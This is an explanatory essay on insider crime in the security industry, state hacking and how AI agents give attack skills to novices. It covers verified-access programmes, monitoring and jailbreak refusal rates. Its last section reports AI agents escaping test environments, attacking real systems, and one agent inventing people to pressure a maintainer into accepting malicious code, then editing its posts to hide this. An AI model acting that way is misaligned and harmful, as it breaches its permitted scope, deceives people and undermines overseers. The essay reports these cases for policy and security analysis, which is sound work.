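All four men must have known that what they did was illegal. The law probably failed to deter them because they thought detection unlikely, and for two years or more they were right. Secrecy also weakened the threat to their reputations. Martino had a chat window that his clients could not see, and Williams used a false name.

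Family ties did not stop Martino or Williams either, though each had a wife and two young children. In the Dutch police data, family ties were associated with lower odds of cybercrime, and two cases do not contradict that average. But family can also give someone a reason to want more money, as Williams's lawyer claimed it had for him.

Colleagues who might have discouraged the BlackCat attacks took part in them instead. Goldberg said that an accomplice, whom prosecutors later identified as Martino, recruited him to "try and ransom some companies". So Martino found partners who already had the skills and knew how ransomware gangs operate. Any of the three could have gone to the police, but he would have had to admit his own part.

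### What employers can change

By its own account, DigitalMint already required the client, its lawyers and its insurer to approve every message a negotiator sent, and only three founders could send money. These rules made it hard for a negotiator to steal a ransom payment, but they could not stop Martino from sending other messages through an unapproved channel, probably from his own devices, or from taking his cut from the gang.

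Splitting the negotiator's duties would have made Martino's leaks less valuable. One person could talk to the criminals while another, perhaps at the insurer, kept the policy limit secret and approved each offer. The negotiator would still learn a lot from which offers were approved, and the gang might find the policy in the stolen files anyway. Martino could also have passed on other weaknesses, as he did when he told the gang that the hospitality company badly needed its decryption key and suggested threatening to delete it.

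Having a second person on the case makes collusion at least a little harder. In the hidden chat, Martino warned the gang that he was "working on this with a team member" and would sign in when he could. Since the case came to light, DigitalMint has required a founder to oversee every negotiation. The company could also compare how much each negotiator reduces the first demand, though with only a few cases each, a bad record might be bad luck.

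Two-person approval is most clearly useful at a company like Trenchant, where one person could copy the most valuable code onto a portable drive. If one employee in 100 would steal code for money, and the company paired people at random, both would be willing in only about one pair in 10,000. Collusion is much more likely if a thief can choose the partner. DigitalMint employed both Martino and Martin, so requiring approval from two negotiators would have been useless if those two had been on duty. A company should therefore choose the pairs itself and change them often.

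Logs are useful only if the person they record cannot alter them and someone else reads them. Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all the activity and logs on Trenchant's secure network, so he could probably judge what an investigator would find. A company can send copies of its logs to a separate system, managed by people who do not answer to anyone the logs record. Nobody with access to stolen material, however senior, should supervise the search for the thief. An outside investigator reporting to the board of L3Harris, Trenchant's parent company, would have cost little compared with the losses L3Harris claims.

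DigitalMint now requires its negotiators to work on a platform that records everything they do there. That will make their ordinary work easier to check, but the platform cannot record a conversation on a personal phone. Limits on access also cannot remove every risk, because some employees need dangerous access to do their jobs. Williams, though, was a general manager, and it is doubtful that his job required the ability to copy all the company's code. Employers can review access whenever they promote someone and remove what the new job does not need.

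Help with debt, illness or exhaustion might have reached Goldberg or Williams before they offended. Employers can offer confidential counselling, emergency loans and time away from sensitive work. But people have to ask for this help, and security staff may fear losing a clearance or a promotion if they admit to debt. Williams's wife urged him to slow down, but he refused because he felt responsible for the people who depended on him. Employers could reduce this reluctance by making leave from sensitive posts compulsory, which would also give colleagues a few weeks to notice anything odd in the absent person's work.

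## Who decides which side is the defensive one?

Peter Williams's colleagues at Trenchant legally wrote the exploits he stole, and the company legally sold them to the US government and its allies. Williams committed a crime by taking them to a Russian broker. The code was the same in both cases, and nobody intended to ask the owners of the targeted phones and computers for permission.

A lot of attack work is lawful because a state orders it. Most governments hack to steal secrets, disrupt adversaries or protect themselves, and the United States was one of the first and most active, according to *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026). Intelligence officers and soldiers do some of this work. Others write exploits for well-paying contractors such as Trenchant or work for spyware companies. The best-known spyware company is Israel's NSO Group, whose Pegasus software takes over phones.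 NSO says it sells only to vetted government agencies that fight crime and terrorism, but researchers have found traces of Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists. Israel licensed Pegasus exports, while the US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021.

A penetration tester's main rule is to get permission from the target's owner, so a tester who obeys the rules also respects the owner. A state hacker may also have a scope, a supervisor and a legal basis, but the permission comes from the hacker's own government, so the hacker can follow every instruction and still break into a stranger's computer. The claim that security professionals rarely attack therefore covers only attacks that nobody in authority asked for.

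### Project Raven

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help it build an equivalent of the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) summarises what Reuters learned about the work, partly from nine former team members. CyberPoint had a licence from the US State Department to gather information from communications systems inside and outside the UAE, as long as it did not target Americans. It staffed the project with more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives.

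The team's stated purpose was to help the UAE defend itself against terrorism, but new recruits learned in a second briefing that its real purpose was offensive. It first targeted members of the Islamic State. Later it targeted foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists, and began to sweep up Americans' messages, reportedly including emails of Michelle Obama, then First Lady. Some members raised concerns and helped write a policy on Americans' data, but the team did not always follow it. Neither that policy nor the licence terms that Van Grack and Folio quote would have helped a non-American activist.

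In late 2015 the project moved to DarkMatter, an Emirati company. Some members left, but Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke stayed. CyberPoint had told them they needed a new licence, and they never got one. They arranged for DarkMatter to buy "zero-click" exploits, which work without the phone's owner touching anything, from two American companies. They also supervised the spying and helped design the systems that used these exploits.

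The Justice Department charged the three men with conspiring to commit computer fraud and to break the rules on exporting military services, the first time it had treated hacking as an export offence. In September 2021 they admitted the conduct and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charges after three years if the men kept to its terms. They had to pay $1.685 million between them, Fox Business reported. The individual penalties ranged from $335,000 to $750,000, according to George Mason University's summary of the case. The men also lost their security clearances for life and had to cut their ties with Emirati intelligence and police.

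None of the men went to prison, although they had received explicit warnings. Van Grack, a former senior Justice Department official, and Folio think prosecutors would have struggled to prove that the men knew they were breaking the law. If the team had already been spying on Americans under CyberPoint's licence, the defendants could have said they were only continuing work they believed was lawful. Many other former intelligence staff had done much the same without being charged, which would have supported that defence. A history of respecting official authority therefore probably made the job look normal when the men took it and made their guilt harder to prove.

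The case also worried the American government for reasons unrelated to the activists. Months earlier the CIA had drawn attention to foreign governments hiring former US operatives, which officials said could expose American secrets, according to the Star-Advertiser's *3 former U.S. officials charged in United Arab Emirates hacking scheme*. A House committee then approved a bill to keep former intelligence staff out of certain foreign jobs for 30 months, and Congress passed a version in 2022.

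### Two days to report a flaw

China's government gets involved earlier, when somebody first finds a flaw. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) summarises a regulation issued on 12 July 2021 that took effect that September. Companies that do business in China must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw within 48 hours of discovering it. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists the duty as still in force.

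*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, examined the regulation and the databases behind it. The regulation bars independent researchers from publishing a flaw before there is a fix unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry. It also bars them from releasing code that exploits the flaw or exaggerating its severity. The obvious alternative is to report the flaw privately to the maker, as white hats do elsewhere, but the maker must then pass it to the government within two days, and few makers can fix a flaw that quickly.

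In late 2021 a researcher at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, open-source software that a huge number of systems use. The company followed standard coordinated disclosure by telling the volunteers who maintain Log4j. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company hadn't also reported the flaw to the ministry.

Reports can reach China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, in a few steps:

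1. The industry ministry's database receives the report and shares it with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to computer emergencies.
2. CNCERT/CC runs its own database and gives its partner organisations access to it.
3. The partners include the Beijing office of a State Security bureau, a military contractor that researchers have linked to the hack of an American insurer, and a university centre that studies advanced attacks.

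Cary told The World (2024) that the arrangement was as if everyone in the United States had to report flaws to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and the CIA and NSA were then invited to share the database.

All this shows who has access to the reports, but not that a particular report led to an attack, and the evidence of use is only suggestive. Microsoft saw Chinese state groups use more zero-days in the year after the regulation and called the regulation a "likely" cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is not a trend. They also found that one public Chinese database listed a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Flaws that makers had fixed should still have appeared there, so Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the industry ministry was not passing reports on to the makers. One foreign company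 that obeyed the regulation said it received no reports in return about flaws in its own products.

The regulation could also help defenders. If Chinese security firms can read the reports, they can start detecting attacks before a fix exists. Cary and Del Rosso concede that this would be an advantage over the American system, but they could not confirm that the firms have this access. China's foreign ministry told Insurance Journal (2025) that the rules are meant to prevent leaks of information about flaws and explicitly support reporting directly to makers, including foreign ones.

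Intelligence officers also have a more direct source. The Ministry of State Security runs a separate database with 151 partner companies. Its membership rules require a top-tier company to employ at least 20 people who look for flaws and to submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimums for every tier and got 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year. The real totals could be higher, or lower if companies miss their quotas. Many of these researchers presumably see themselves as defenders, and their employers sell protection.

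### i-Soon's customers

In early 2024 someone leaked internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that sold hacking to government agencies. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the files, told Insurance Journal that the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for a government ministry. Lawfare reported that i-Soon's staff believed security agencies passed exploits from the contest to contractors. In 2017 China had stopped its researchers from travelling to foreign contests, where the flaws they demonstrated went to the makers of the affected products. Staff gossip isn't proof, but if it was right, the same researchers were now supplying attackers by doing the same work for prizes and prestige.

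In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers over hacking from about 2016 to 2023. According to the Justice Department, the targets included the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia, American news organisations, the New York State Assembly and a large religious organisation that had criticised the Chinese government. The company allegedly charged Chinese agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. That is at least 20 times the average price of network access on criminal markets, although the agencies were buying the inbox's contents as well as a way in. China rejects the allegations, and the defendants were still at large when the department announced the charges, so no court has tested them.

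i-Soon did not always wait for orders. The indictment describes it breaking into systems on its own initiative and then offering the data to at least 43 different police and intelligence bureaus. Other private hackers in the same market sold what the government did not want to other buyers. Ordering a break-in and buying its results afterwards are very different for anyone who relies on lawful authority, because in the second case nobody in authority had decided that the victim should be a target.

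### Keep the flaw or report it?

American agencies also find flaws and keep some of them. Since 2010 they have been supposed to decide which through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose existence the government revealed only in 2014. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023* describes the steps:

1. An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description to a secretariat and recommends keeping or disclosing it.
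2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. They include the CIA, the NSA and the Departments of State, Energy and Homeland Security.
3. If the agencies disagree, a board of their representatives votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to do it. If not, the board reconsiders every year, and within one business day if the government learns that criminals or foreign states are using the flaw.

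The board also has intermediate options, such as limiting how agencies may use a flaw.

Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. The only annual figures released so far are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal 2023 agencies disclosed 39 flaws, 29 of them new and 10 that they had kept secret in earlier years. The appendix doesn't include how many new flaws they kept secret. If the 29 were 90% of the new flaws, agencies kept about three, and if they were half, agencies kept 29. Nobody collects figures on how many of the 39 flaws the makers later fixed.

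The process also has gaps. It exempts flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding. A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers will insist on a non-disclosure agreement, so the exemption covers flaws that other buyers are particularly likely to have. Between 2010 and 2013 the process barely operated, and the NSA internally reviewed the flaws it held. Except for the duty to report to Congress, the process is still policy rather than law, so a president can change it.

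Rob Joyce, then White House cybersecurity coordinator and a former head of the NSA's hacking unit, defended the process in *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent* (2017). He argued that the government needs exploits to trace attackers and gather evidence against them, and that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament" because no rival would do the same. He added that disclosure would probably not fix the particular flaws that rivals use.

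Joyce's last point depends on how often two parties find the same flaw. Suppose an agency keeps a flaw secret for seven years, about as long as flaws typically survived in one study by the research organisation RAND. If the chance that someone hostile finds it is 5% a year, the chance over the whole period is about 30%, and at 20% a year it is about 79%. These yearly rates are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure because spies and criminals keep their discoveries secret. Healey and Daniel argue that the process has to change because AI is about to uncover a very large number of flaws. With more finders, the same flaw should be found more than once more often, which weakens the case for keeping any single flaw secret.

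Secret hacking tools can also leak, as they did in 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools that exploited products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet, among others. Healey concluded in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that under the government's own stated policy the NSA should almost certainly have told those companies about the flaws. The next year hackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea used another of the leaked exploits in WannaCry, ransomware that forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The NSA staff who found the flaw it exploited had presumably broken no rule. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, but many machines did not have it.

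### Which buyers are acceptable?

On 24 February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, the broker that bought Williams's stolen exploits, along with its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and companies. The State Department used a law against trade secret theft that had never been applied before, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions freeze the targets' property under US jurisdiction and generally bar Americans from dealing with them.

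The theft alone would have justified action, but the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026) also cites Operation Zero for offering millions of dollars for exploits against American software, not telling the makers about the flaws and trying to sell to foreign intelligence agencies. Brokers that supply Western governments also pay for exploits, keep them from the makers and sell to intelligence agencies. They differ from Operation Zero in their customers. Operation Zero advertised that it sold only to countries outside NATO, and the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says the broker named the Russian government as a client.

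The Treasury also had reason to treat Operation Zero differently because its customers could use the tools for ransomware. One of the people sanctioned, who used to work with the broker, is a suspected member of the Trickbot cybercrime gang. That is a difference in risk, though the Treasury did not identify a ransomware attack that used the broker's exploits.

The sanctions also affect people who have stolen nothing. An American who finds a flaw at home and sells it to Operation Zero now breaks the law, and can owe a civil penalty even without knowing that the buyer is under sanctions. A researcher in St Petersburg, where the company is based, faces no such ban from his own government. Each state's rules favour its own buyers, so a professional who only obeys local law will end up on the side his state prefers.

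### Obeying orders and answering for the work

The best argument for state hacking is that someone has to be able to break into criminals' systems. In 2023 the FBI got inside the BlackCat gang's network and offered hundreds of victims a way to unlock their files. A court had authorized the FBI to do this without the gang's consent. Police search houses on similar terms, and few people think an officer carrying out a lawful search needs to decide whether each one is ethical.

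Individual judgement can also be worse than official judgement. An exploit developer does not see the intelligence that might justify an operation. According to his lawyer, Williams weighed the likely harm himself and still sold to Operation Zero. A profession would be hard to trust if each member decided alone which government deserved help.

But if an order were enough to excuse a hacker, it would excuse i-Soon's staff as well as the NSA's. Defenders of American practice can fairly reply that American orders are subject to courts, a legislature and review, while China's agencies lack such independent checks. Their case then depends on how well the checks work. Raven had a State Department licence, and the team still swept up Americans' emails. According to Van Grack and Folio, the public learned about it from disgruntled employees, campaigners and journalists. The professionals doing the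 work were among the few people who could see that the checks had failed.

Professional codes offer limited help. ISC2 tells members to resolve conflicts between its canons in the order they are listed, which puts protecting society ahead of acting legally and serving an employer. But the canon does not specify whose society, and an officer who spies on a foreign ministry can sincerely believe the work protects people at home.

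A person's responsibility depends partly on what they can find out. Raven's operators knew that their targets included reporters and activists, and they could resign, as some did when DarkMatter took over. Most people who write exploits never see a target list, but they can still ask which agencies buy the tools and whether the company has ever cut off a customer for misusing one, and turn down the job if nobody will answer.

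## What changes when AI gives attack skills to people outside the profession?

Most of the restraints on security professionals come with the profession. People usually gain a good salary, a security clearance and clients who trust them during the years they spend learning to break into networks. AI models can now give much of that skill in an afternoon to someone with no such career to protect.

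### Ability and motive

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings, but the warning is the part relevant to security professionals.

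Amodei argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the risk from individuals stays fairly low while only a few highly trained people have the ability. Those people also tend to lack the motive. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a stable and disciplined character and "a lot to lose". Exceptions such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks, are rare.

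A capable enough AI model would break this link, because it could guide a person of average ability through the whole process and fix problems along the way. Someone who wants to kill but lacks the skill would then have the virologist's ability without the virologist's reasons not to use it.

Amodei worries most about biology. He thinks the argument also holds for cyberattacks, but he gives them only a paragraph because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have some hope of keeping up. His company sells the kind of model he warns about, so he knows what such models can do and has an interest in how governments regulate them.

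Amodei's argument fits computer security less well than virology. The expert he describes resembles an American penetration tester with a mortgage and a security clearance, but the people who could already attack networks include Conti's programmers, i-Soon's staff and teenagers too young to have a career. Ability and motive already coincided more often in computing, so AI has less of a gap to close between them. But it can close that gap more completely, because an AI model can carry out most of a computer attack by itself, while a would-be poisoner still needs a laboratory and materials.

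### One million adults

Imagine a country of one million adults, with all its numbers invented. In this country 1,000 people can carry out a serious attack on a company's network. One in 1,000 of these experts is willing to do it, as is one in 200 of everyone else. The country therefore has one attacker, plus 4,995 people who would attack if they knew how. If AI makes a share s of them capable, then

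attackers = 1,000 × 1/1,000 + 999,000 × 1/200 × s

| Share of willing outsiders whom AI makes capable (s) | Expert attackers | New attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 500 | 501 |

Most of the increase comes from the size of the outside population. If outsiders were as honest as experts, with one in 1,000 willing to attack, giving 1% of the willing outsiders the skills to do it would still raise the total from one attacker to about 11. The argument therefore requires only that security professionals were few, not that they had better characters than other people, which the research on students and offenders never established.

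A novice with an AI model will probably do less damage than an expert, so counting attackers overstates the harm. If each new attacker did a tenth as much damage as an expert, 50 of them would do as much as five experts. Amodei expects some experts to do more damage with AI than before.

### What novices can now do

The value of s depends on how much of the work a model can do for someone who does not understand it. In 2025 the research organisation RAND gave people "capture the flag" challenges, hacking exercises in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. Participants had up to eight hours and the best chatbots available that August. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even among participants with some security background.

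Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code. Claude Code is an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers wrote plain instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

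The 2025 participants had to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out, but an agent runs the commands itself. The models had also improved by April 2026, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of better models from that of agents. The systems in these exercises also always contain a flaw, and nobody is defending them.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tested them on harder targets. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. It told the models to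 take over the research section's Windows systems by recovering an administrator's password hash, and gave them no other guidance.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, less than three hours' pay for the median American security analyst. The median run with GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, about the average price criminals pay for access to one victim.

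Real attackers would face more difficulties than the models did in AISI's test. No staff were watching the test network, and it had no cloud services or real users. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections, and a mistake in a router's settings let the models reach protected machines more easily than intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the same models would be much less helpful to members of the public. The test did not measure how much a model would help a human attacker.

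Nobody can switch off a downloaded model or watch how its owner uses it. TechInformed reports that government agencies tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average. The best open-weight model of June 2026 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network.

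Real attacks also provide evidence. In August 2025 Anthropic said it had banned a user who built ransomware with its Claude models and sold it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The user apparently could not have written the difficult parts alone. Such reports cover only the users a company has caught, and the company has to guess their skill from what they typed.

The NCSC said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using agent software originally written for penetration testers, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Three weeks earlier, experts had seen no increase in the exploitation of flaws to match the number that AI was helping to uncover (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks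 in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both reports can be true if attackers who would have struck anyway have started using AI. Victims may also take weeks to report incidents.

### What AI does not supply

People without attack skills could already buy attack services from booters, access brokers and the gangs that rent out ransomware. The NCSC noted that the attackers' AI agents used tools that gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that the weaknesses they targeted were all familiar. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals much.

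For established criminals, then, AI mostly cuts costs. It changes more for newcomers, who used to have to find criminal sellers and risk being cheated by them. Someone who runs an open model themselves does not have to trust a seller. People who buy illegally resold access still do, because they have little recourse if the seller disappears.

A better objection is that it is hard to make money from attacks. An agent can break into a network and write a ransom note, but the attacker still has to get the victim to pay and then launder the money. If ten times as many people attacked companies, total ransom payments would probably not grow tenfold, so the average attacker would earn less. Outsiders who want money will therefore probably be disappointed, and some will give up.

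Making extortion unprofitable does not help a company whose files attackers have already encrypted, and it does not deter people who attack for reasons other than money. AI may increase the share of attackers who are indifferent to profit, which would make this approach less effective.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that few people may want to do what AI makes possible. Most lone attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and may lack the patience for months of work on a biological weapon. He calls this "very flimsy protection", since motives change, terrorists can be patient and a plague has to happen only once. Impatience is less of an obstacle to attacking computers, because AI agents finished RAND's challenges within an hour. But the "only once" argument is much weaker for ransomware than for plagues, because thousands of ransomware attacks already happen each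 quarter.

Defenders gain from AI too. OpenAI says its models have found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and written exploits for 948 flaws in Linux (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*). It says it reported all of these flaws and the maintainers fixed them. The NCSC's chief said maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in free use of its models for groups that help secure open-source software.

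A fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can also use AI more freely than defenders (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A hospital that lets an agent change its network has to worry about disrupting intensive care, whereas an attacker can let an agent loose without caring what it breaks. Large software makers will probably benefit most, while small organisations that already postpone updates will face more people able to exploit the delay.

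### Professional standing as a permit

AI companies can train models to refuse help with attacks, but the refusals also hinder defenders. Attackers and defenders use the same skills, so a request rarely shows what the person wants. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which someone could ask in order to fix the code or to attack it.

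OpenAI responded with a verified access programme, launched on 5 February 2026. Ordinary users get a model with strict limits on attack-related work, and security workers who pass certain checks get fewer refusals. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that by August OpenAI had split the programme, now called Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company introduced three.

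| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration tests, writing exploits |
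| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

Anthropic and OpenAI mainly check individuals' identities. Anthropic asks for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid account, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key, which makes an account hard to steal. Neither company promises to approve everyone who passes.

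Organisations have to prove that they do the work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show Anthropic an accreditation such as CREST or the NCSC's CHECK scheme, or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm that has neither must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Every organisation in this tier must also declare that it does background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier with the US government.

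Professional standing becomes more valuable when it also helps firms get access to AI models. An expelled member of ISC2 can still sell penetration tests, but a firm that loses its CREST accreditation might now also lose its easiest route to a model that its competitors use. That would widen the gap between trusted and untrusted income in the inequality for reputation. The effect depends on whether AI companies hear of misconduct, and CREST often keeps its cases confidential.

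Approved users still face limits. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI forbids stealing data and testing systems without authorisation or beyond its limits. Staying within the scope that a client signs has therefore become a condition of using the tool as well as a legal requirement.

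Both companies also monitor approved users. OpenAI uses automated monitors to look for suspicious activity. Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data, and an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* says that people review the safety flags the company's systems raise. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time.

### Who the programmes exclude

Freelance testers cannot apply to either company for the tier that covers writing exploits. This is awkward for bounty hunters, because Apple pays its highest rewards for working chains of exploits. Firms are better off, but Anthropic's basic approval covers only independent bug hunting and work on a firm's own systems. They need a second approval to use the model on clients' systems.

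Some people are refused or lose access to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber without learning why. On OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* describes a user who passed the identity check on a new account but was still refused. Another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, describes a user who lost access a day after receiving it. These are individual complaints and may not be typical. By contrast, a professional whose certification is revoked can usually learn the reason and appeal.

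Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might repurpose the capability. It also considers whether a government could force an organisation to share its access, which would probably count against a company in China. An AI company is therefore deciding for itself which state hackers to trust, and it can refuse people whose work is lawful in their own country.

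Governments have also imposed limits. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI then released its Sol model only to approved customers at his request, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. He had reviewed research on Fable and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. A rule based on nationality also excludes honest foreign testers and doesn't restrict an American like Goldberg.

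Members have also objected to how the companies use their data. In late October 2026 OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members with personal accounts that it would use their sessions "to improve our models", even if they had chosen not to share data. Johnson reports that some feared they would be training a competitor. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, replied that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data to prevent misuse. Stored sessions remain a problem for client work because they may describe weaknesses that a client has not yet fixed. The client then has to trust the AI company's staff as well as the tester.

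### Would the checks have stopped the BlackCat insiders?

An identity check would have confirmed Goldberg, Martino and Martin's identities and their jobs at real security companies. A background check might have found nothing, since Martino was already committing crimes when DigitalMint hired him. All three could plausibly have joined a verified access programme.

Vetting still helps. In the imaginary country, if the programme admits all 1,000 experts and the model refuses everyone else, there is one attacker instead of 51. The BlackCat insiders are real examples of this kind of attacker. But the programme works this well only if the refusals hold and the other 4,995 willing people have no good alternative, and each new open-weight model makes that less likely.

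Monitoring can notice some things that vetting cannot, because it continues after the person has been approved.

| Case | Could vetting catch it? | Could monitoring catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal posing as a testing firm | Often | Sometimes |
| Member who falls into debt and turns to crime | No | Sometimes |
| Thief using an honest member's account | No, though a security key makes the theft harder | Sometimes |
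| Tester attacking a company that is not a client | No | Only if a reviewer asks for the client's permission |
| Negotiator leaking a client's insurance limit | No | No, unless the negotiator uses the model to do it |
| Attacker using a downloaded model | No | No |

Monitoring AI use would have done little about Martino's most profitable crime, which required only his clients' secrets and a chat window. It might have caught the attacks if the men had used a monitored model for them. The early stages would have looked like an ordinary penetration test, but the $10 million demand to a medical device company would not have.

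Reviewers would also have to deal with many false alarms. Suppose ten of a programme's 10,000 members misuse it, and the monitors flag nine of the ten along with 1% of the honest members. Of the roughly 109 flagged accounts, only about one in twelve would belong to a wrongdoer. Reviewers would then have to ask the flagged members for a signed scope without driving away the honest ones. If the programme withdrew access automatically, about a hundred honest professionals would lose it.

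Monitoring also matters for users outside the programme. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The model refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would still get past Astra at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). But ten attempts are easier to notice than one, and OpenAI applies stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it considers high-risk.

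Members of these programmes have given the company their names and often their employers' names, and attacks through their accounts leave records. In Becker's terms, this raises the chance of conviction, but a professional who knows that can use a downloaded model for the crime instead.

### Agents that have no career to lose

An AI agent can have a tester's skill, but it has no salary, licence or family to lose and cannot be imprisoned. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and code. According to Martin's September article on the NCSC, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

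The most detailed account is AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In July AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, giving them open internet access and switching off the filters that block dangerous requests. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

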